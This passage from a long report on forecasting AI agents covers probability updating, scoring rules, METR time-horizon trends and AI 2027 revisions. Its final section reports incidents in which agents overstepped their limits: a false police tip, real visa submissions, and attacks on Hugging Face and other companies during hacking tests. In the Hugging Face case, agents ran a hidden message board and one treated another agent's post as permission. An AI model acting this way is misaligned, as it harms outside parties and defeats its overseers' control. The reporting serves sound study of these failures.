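The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the answer will be yes, divided by its probability if the answer will be no. Suppose that three months into the forecast, the best new model has a horizon of only 44 hours. The forecaster judges that a result this weak would occur in 15% of the futures that end above 160 hours and in 60% of those that don't. The ratio is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so the odds fall from 9 to 1 (a probability of 0.90) to 2.25 to 1 (a probability of 0.69). Allowing for the 25% chance of a missing figure, the probability of a yes is 0.75 × 0.69 = 0.52.

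If the model instead reached 80 hours, and that result were five times as likely in futures that end in success as in those that don't, the odds would rise to 45 to 1, but the probability would rise only from 0.90 to 0.98. A confident forecaster should therefore change their estimate more after disappointing results than after encouraging ones.

Choosing the ratio is hard. A single measurement with a wide margin of error is weak evidence, so the noisier the measurement, the closer the ratio should be to 1. After the Claude Opus 4.6 result, METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even so, a noisy result can justify a large revision if it is surprising enough, and Cotra revised her forecasts for 2026 after the Opus 4.6 result.

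Evidence can also overlap. Cao and colleagues have their forecasting agent check that each new factor isn't already part of the starting probability, and merge factors that share a cause. If the forecaster in the example counted METR's weak result and a news story about it separately, the odds would fall to 0.56 to 1 and the probability to 0.36, even though the story added no new evidence.

### Calibration and scores

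A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Even 20 outcomes don't show much, because if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 independent events, 14 will happen on average, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. Questions about agents are rarely independent, since one surprising year for time horizons could decide ten of them at once.

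Calibration alone is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who answered 33% to every yes-or-no question in Metaculus's spring tournament would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Scoring rules reward both calibration and probabilities close to 0 or 1 when the forecaster has good reason for them.

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

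| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.45 | −0.40 | −1.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the event doesn't happen, having forecast 99% instead of 90% adds only 0.17 to the Brier penalty but doubles the logarithmic one. A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong gets an infinite logarithmic penalty.

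Both scores are proper, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 0.67 and reports it expects a Brier score of 0.67 × 0.33² + 0.33 × 0.67² ≈ 0.22. Reporting 0.90 instead worsens the expected score to 0.27. Some plausible rules are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the same person would do best by reporting 1.

The choice between proper scores can still matter. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained with five scores as the reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the smallest calibration error.

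### Combining forecasters

Averaging several forecasts usually helps because some errors cancel. Suppose three people assign the example question probabilities of 0.45, 0.67 and 0.85. The mean is 0.66, the median is 0.67, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.68, so the choice of method hardly matters here. If the third person says 0.99 instead, the median stays at 0.67, the mean rises to 0.70 and the odds method gives 0.85. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions, which limits the influence of a reckless forecaster but also that of someone who knows something the others don't.

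Averaging forecasts reduces error only if the forecasters' errors differ. With seven equally good forecasters whose errors are independent, averaging cuts the variance of the error by 86%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it cuts the variance by only 9%. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast the same football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Pooling the forecasts improved on the average model's Brier score by less than 1%.

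Accuracy also depends on the forecaster's skill. Metaculus regularly compares bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below. One point is a difference of about 1% in the probability given to the actual outcome.

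A group forecast about agents can go wrong if everyone starts from METR's chart, because their extrapolations will agree closely and share the chart's errors. Adding a forecaster who starts from agents' success rates inside companies, or from spending on computing, may improve the group forecast more than adding another extrapolation of the chart, even if that forecaster is less accurate alone.

### Do one-off events have probabilities?

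Some people reject putting probabilities on events like this at all. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war or for the price of copper twenty years ahead. Frequentists define a probability as how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. December 2027 will happen only once, so the 0.67 can't be a probability in that sense.

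The usual reply is that a probability can also measure how strongly someone should expect an event, given the evidence, and that people can't avoid such judgements. Suppose a company can spend $1 million now on safeguards that would prevent a $2 million loss if month-long agents arrive next year. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance is above 50%. A manager who refuses to give a probability still has to decide whether to buy them, and so has to act as if the chance is above or below 50%. Stating the number lets other people criticise it.

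One-off forecasts can also be tested together, even if no two questions are alike. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), and nobody could reliably beat that if such probabilities were meaningless. Cao and colleagues found that, for questions that resolved in April and May 2026, prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket scored 0.106 and 0.149, respectively.

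This evidence covers short-range questions, many about share prices and other familiar subjects. Few people have a long record of scored forecasts about new technology several years ahead, so the objection is stronger for such forecasts. It also applies to false precision, because the 0.67 rests on a guess about publication and a choice of trend. An honest forecaster would report it with the range from about 0.3 to 0.85 in the sensitivity table.

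### What AI forecasters can add

AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on short-range questions. In Metaculus's tournaments, the best bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by summer 2026 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July that year, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that AI had probably caught up.

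Critics dispute the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time, as the Institute acknowledges. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that forecasters could see the market price for market questions. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August demonstrably beat that price. A system that copies a good price will score well, but it can't do this for a new question about agents that has no market. The first objection applies less to Metaculus's results, because its professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season.

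Cao and colleagues built a system that beat market prices. It calculates a starting probability from a quantitative model that fits the question, then adjusts it for news the model doesn't cover. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the system scored 0.123 on Polymarket (lower is better), compared with 0.134 for GPT-5.4 with ordinary web search and 0.149 for the market. Almost all of its advantage over the market came from shares and cryptocurrencies, where standard price models exist, and very little came from sports. Time horizons also have a numerical trend to start from, so the method should suit them fairly well.

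In an August 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues write that agents can find dated evidence, run calculations, call specialist models and revise a forecast as information arrives. An agent could rerun the worked example whenever METR publishes a new figure. It could also check for forecasts that contradict each other, such as a higher probability of reaching 320 hours than of reaching 160. In one preregistered study in the survey, AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident.

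The survey also reports that leading models tended to give probabilities higher than the observed frequencies on prediction markets, and that longer reasoning could make this worse by raising their confidence without new evidence. Models often settled on a forecast before writing out their reasoning, so a persuasive explanation may not describe how the model reached its number. They also updated too little and inconsistently on events after their training data ended, which is a serious weakness in a field where horizons may double every few months. Impressive results on past questions can mean little, because the answers may have been in the training data. The safest test is to record an agent's probabilities before the outcome is known and score them afterwards.

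## Forecasts of AI agents and how they have fared

Forecasters have used four main methods to predict what AI agents will be able to do. Some fit curves to benchmark scores, some rely on individual judgement, and some model how AI might speed up AI research. Research institutes also poll panels of experts and skilled forecasters. Several of these forecasts can now be checked, but the boldest are about 2027 and later.

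### Extrapolating benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs and tests check the fixes. The method assumes that a single level of general ability largely explains a model's scores on many benchmarks, and that the best models' ability rises at a steady rate.

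They measured ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The gap between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64%. The forecast then takes two steps:

Elo rating = c × release date + d

score = logistic(e × Elo rating + f)

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the S-curve to all the models but the straight line only to those that set a record when they came out, because they wanted to predict the performance of the best model available at a given time. To see how the steps combine, suppose the best agent scores 33%, the top rating rises by 100 points a year, and each 100 points adds 0.9 to the natural logarithm of the agent's odds of success. The best agent would then score about 55% after one year and 75% after two.

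The researchers first backtested this method and five others, checking how well each would have predicted results that were already known. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

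| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| One number summarising scores on several benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The summary number did best in the backtest, but the researchers chose Elo because nearly every leading model had a rating. They started from release dates because most developers no longer disclosed how much computing they used for training. The backtest only weakly supports year-ahead forecasts of agents, because it used general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and some of its test periods lasted only two months.

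They made two forecasts for January 2026. The "low-elicitation" forecast of 54% was for agents in a simple scaffold not tuned to the benchmark. The "high-elicitation" forecast of 87% was for agents in the best publicly reported scaffolds. The gap between scaffolds was large when they wrote, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in theirs and 62% in the best public one.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about as high as any public result by January. The same model scored about 74% on the benchmark maintainers' leaderboard, which runs every model in one minimal scaffold. The high forecast was about 6 points above Anthropic's reported score, within the method's typical error, and the low forecast was about 20 points below the leaderboard score.

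The method predicted the best score fairly well but overestimated how much the scaffold would matter. It implied a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate scaffolds, but the real gap was about 7, probably because developers trained models to do on their own what scaffolds used to help with, such as planning and checking their work. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress could be faster because their data came mostly from before models learned to reason at length.

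Uncertainty grows quickly in their other forecasts. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, the machine learning benchmark, around December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Almost any outcome would fit an interval that wide, so it is little help in planning for 2027.

### One forecaster's year

Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured 50% horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but recent growth might have been faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

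METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With ten months of the year left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it. Her January percentiles fit a bell curve on the logarithm of the horizon, which gives less than a 1% chance of exceeding 100 hours. So either her January range was much too narrow or her March revision was too large.

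METR's November update put the time horizon of recent models at about a working week, according to Faisal. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. But her forecasts are for the end of December, and developers have since released stronger models than GPT-6 Astra, the model named in the press accounts. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would reach about 97 hours by the end of December.

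Errors in the human task times make the verdict even less certain. With the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated, the 40-hour figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That range includes Cotra's January median and nearly reaches her March figure. The growth rate is a fairer test because such errors barely affect it. Her January median required a doubling about every six months, and her March figure, counting from Opus 4.6, required a doubling about every three and a half months. METR's estimate of 3.6 months clearly supports the March revision.

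In January Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development (R&D) by the end of 2026. She later began to think this was too high, but Opus 4.6 persuaded her that it was about right. Full automation almost certainly won't happen in the remaining weeks, but that would be consistent with her forecast, since events given a 10% chance usually don't happen.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

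The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over coding at a leading American company in early 2027, then research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. He also acknowledged that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. The story would be wrong if events happened a year late, even if they unfolded as it describes.

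Forecast dates depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict this loop could compress many years of progress into months.

The loop speeds up progress only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further advances. Suppose an advance takes a company one year, and the resulting AI increases its total research effort by 30%. If the next advance of the same size needs 20% more effort, it takes 1.2/1.3 years, or about 11 months. If it needs 40% more effort, it takes about 13 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the work.

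The group later replaced the scenario's dates with a quantitative model. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Two large changes contributed to the shift. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and reduced the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one.

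A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. With steady doubling, the required horizon would arrive on these dates:

| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | Late 2031 | Spring 2030 |
| One working year | Early 2031 | Autumn 2029 |

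The dates in the table depend about twice as much on the doubling time as on the required horizon. Every date is later than Kokotajlo's median under the same assumptions, because in the group's model each doubling can also take less time than the last. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach a horizon of one working year around May 2028 instead of autumn 2029.

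This assumption of faster-than-exponential growth is the most disputed part of the model. The group argues that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some finite date. One reader, a physicist, objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that AI only has to exceed what one person could do in a career. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of software work, and steady exponential growth can reach a ten-year horizon.

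That objection defeats the argument from infinity, but doubling times might shrink for another reason. Cotra suggested in March that if very long projects split into shorter pieces that agents can already do, horizons measured in solo human time might start growing faster than exponentially. METR's 3.6-month estimate is compatible with this but doesn't demonstrate it, because steady exponential growth could produce the same doubling time.

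Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed this dispute among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. Another was that nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group tracks the excess over 1. If the uplift is 1.5 and the excess doubles every six months, the uplift reaches 5 after 18 months. Uplift is more closely related than time horizons to what the group wants to forecast, but it is harder for outsiders to measure than a benchmark score.

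### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the feedback loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

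Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

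Lifland and colleagues responded with a large revision five days later. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This figure follows if AI's 80% share applies to the logarithm of a twofold speed-up, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

The group's new forecast is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone beyond the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All the members now expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies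 superintelligence within a year.

These forecasts rely heavily on one estimate, which critics have questioned in several ways. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of data. METR's figure from benchmark scores was 1.9, but reasonable alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Applying the 80% share to 1.4 reduces AI's contribution from 1.7 to about 1.3. METR suggested that the figure for all developers may be lower because benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only catching up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

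The usual reply is that METR saw stronger evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted material to avoid helping competitors. This is a reason to take METR's judgement seriously, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, and METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

Another objection is that Anthropic's models improved in one jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a leap at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. It is also possible that there was both a jump and an acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The difference matters for the forecasts because a jump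 happens once, while a feedback loop should keep producing faster progress.

The acceleration might also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves by how well they predicted held-out data, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain a further doubling after October 2025. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

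Even if AI is the cause of faster progress, the feedback loop may weaken. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the assessment gives strong evidence that the first stage works. For the second, a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI labour from helping much, but such a shortage could still arise later, when AI supplies far more labour and experiments remain limited. Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow.

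Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In its November update, METR found models weaker at judgement, and Naam argues that *AI 2027* already overstates what agents can do on real research work by a factor of about 100. Someone persuaded by Naam could accept that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising twice as fast and still doubt that AI will replace the company's researchers in 2027.

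### Panels of experts

Research institutes also poll panels of AI experts and superforecasters and report the median answer. Pooling answers helps only if the respondents' errors differ, and panelists may share a bias, such as a strong tendency to predict that the status quo will continue.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. For example, a question might ask when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by the end of the century.

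The question asks for a median date assuming the milestone happens this century, which makes the answers earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone an 80% chance of happening this century and answers 2050. That implies only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the forecaster's unconditional median must be later.

The milestone is also much harder than automating AI research. AI has to beat strong professionals in every such occupation, including those where results take years to judge, so the date depends on the last occupation in which it succeeds. AI could replace human AI researchers in 2027 and still fall short in some other profession for a long time. In the AI Futures Project's scenarios this gap is brief, because the automated researchers quickly solve whatever remains. A panel that gives a late date may therefore expect slower automation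 of research, or a longer delay after it.

An answer such as 2050 may take decades to check. Shorter questions put to the same kinds of people provide a better test.

### Who erred, and in which direction

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's 50% horizon to eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that GPT-5's horizon was only a little over two hours and that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

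The table lists Greenblatt's figures alongside the forecasts by Cotra and by Pimpale and colleagues. Most are single numbers without probabilities, so the table compares direction and size instead of applying a scoring rule.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, best SWE-Bench score by January 2026 | 87% | About 81% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffold | 54% | About 74% |
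| Cotra, January forecast of the 50% horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November |
| Greenblatt, speed-up of AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
| Greenblatt, 50% horizon by August 2025 if progress were very fast | 8 hours | A little over 2 hours |

Three of the four forecasts about 2026 were too low, and the fourth was slightly too high. The eight-hour horizon was about three and a half times the actual one, but Greenblatt had offered it as an example of what very fast progress might look like, not as the expected result.

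Forecasts that extrapolate AI companies' combined revenue can be too low for a reason unrelated to AI's abilities. Faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year, so the total's growth rate rises even if no company speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd pointed out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If the slower company starts with twice the revenue of the faster one, and they grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second.

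Anthropic has made a much bolder forecast, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of this at about 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the forecast will be a clear overestimate by a developer.

### Should later forecasts be higher?

If forecasters have been too cautious several times in a row, the size of any correction to the next forecast should depend on how many of their mistakes were independent. The underestimates in the table all concern the same year and the same few companies, so one surprise, such as unusually effective reinforcement learning, could explain all of them.

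For n errors with an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent errors is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten underestimates with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. If luck and lasting bias vary by equal amounts from one forecaster to another, the best estimate of a forecaster's lasting bias is 55% of the average miss. It would be 91% if the ten errors were independent. (The fraction is m / (m + 1), where m is the equivalent number of independent errors.) A forecaster whose outcomes averaged 1.67 times the prediction, the ratio of 40 hours to 24, should therefore raise the next forecast by about a third instead of two-thirds.

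But a forecaster may already have made the correction by using newer data. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods. Applying each to the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, gives these forecasts for METR's update on 20 November 2026:

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
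| Since 2024 | 89 days | 89 hours |

The outcome of about 40 hours is close to the middle forecast. Cotra's January median was low because she started from the long-run trend and adjusted it only slightly. Switching to the recent trend fixes that mistake, so a forecaster who also added an allowance for past underestimates would count the same evidence twice.

Nobody could have known in January which period would predict best, and extrapolating the fastest trend would have given a forecast that was too high. The highest of the three forecasts is almost five times the lowest, while Cotra's 80th percentile is 2.7 times her 20th. Her record therefore supports a wider range at least as strongly as a higher median. The AI Futures Project's revisions also support a wider range. Kokotajlo's expected dates moved later after the original scenario and then earlier again in 2026, so correcting for excessive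 optimism at the end of 2025 would have made the next forecasts worse.

There is a good case for correcting forecasts that still rely on slow historical trends, especially for tasks that a program can check. The same correction doesn't carry over to forecasts of agents' economic effects. In the earlier example of programming jobs, the chance that a developer would have an agent with a 160-hour horizon by the end of 2028 was 90%, and the chance that this would lead to a 10% fall in jobs was 9%. Raising the first figure to 97% raises the second only to 10%, because most of the doubt is about what firms will do with the agents.

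## When agents act beyond what they were authorised to do

An agent's action is unauthorised if neither its deployer nor its user asked for or permitted it. In the earlier billing case at Anthropic, an automatic check blocked the attempt. In 2026, other agents broke into the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the agents' tasks.

The definition depends on what people permitted, so we can apply it without deciding whether agents have intentions. It also separates unauthorised actions from three other ways an agent can cause harm. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to £500 a month on office supplies.

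| Problem | Example | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The agent orders 50 boxes of paper instead of 5, still within the limit | The agent's reliability |
| Badly worded instruction | A manager asks for the cheapest paper, and the agent buys some that doesn't fit the printer | The instruction |
| Misuse | An employee has the agent order goods to resell privately | Who may use the agent, and for what |
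| Unauthorised action | The agent finds a manager's card details in a shared folder and uses them to exceed the limit | The agent's training, its access, or both |

A real case can belong in more than one row. In July 2026 Anthropic ran a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data, or send anything destructive. Anthropic had not forbidden it to submit forms.

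The tip was an unauthorised action, although the instructions were careless and, read literally, allowed it. Nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do, so a better test than the literal wording is whether the person who gave the instructions would have agreed if the agent had asked first. Anthropic would surely have refused to let a model send invented evidence to the police.

### A permitted goal and forbidden means

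The limits of an agent's authorisation are harder to draw when it pursues exactly the goal it was given. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture the flag challenge, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

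The nine runs count as unauthorised because AISI could not have given permission to attack computers that belonged to other people. The goal was legitimate, since AISI wanted the model to get the data and hacking was the point of the exercise. AISI also knew that the model could reach the internet, but being able to reach a system is different from having permission to attack it.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a more mundane example, a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. This was unauthorised because Anthropic had asked only for a practice run, although an employee who did the same might call it initiative.

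### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 happened in July, when agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The test, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, but gave the agents no direct internet access. Agents running on an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

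The behaviour had started during training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a software service they shared, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. The service became a message board where agents exchanged discoveries, including ways to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed. Their repairs accidentally erased the board. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

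Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were behind it and disclosed this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

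The difficulty of the test helps explain why the agents went so far. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a previously unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other task. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible.

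The other feature was the scoring. Many agents already had the right flag but had read online that the test also checked how an agent obtained it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days in search of a solution that would pass. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Some agents raised the question of permission in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Another paused, then took a different agent's "GO" post on the board as authorisation and went ahead. This is the failure Reid and colleagues warned about, since an agent can't pass on permission it never had. Other agents refused to take part.

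OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed some of its largest training runs, and began isolating its test environments more strictly. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. In later ExploitGym tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. Ordinary users therefore probably face a much smaller risk than the incident suggests, although OpenAI measured the reduction in a test built after the incident.

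### Other companies look at their own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which models had broken into three real organisations. These runs were also capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment, which an outside firm had built, left them connected.

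Claude Opus 4.7 did the most harm, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before it was taken down about an hour later. It then used credentials from one of those systems, at a security company, to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

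The search also missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for an independent review by METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the missed incident shows that such a rate depends partly on how thoroughly a company looks.

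Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Meta case as a model hacking a real company during a safety test.

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder incidents, including the false police tip. Models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their tools. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that there were 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and that the State Department processed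 none of them.

The model sent the tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, but it ended up as spam and investigators never received it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

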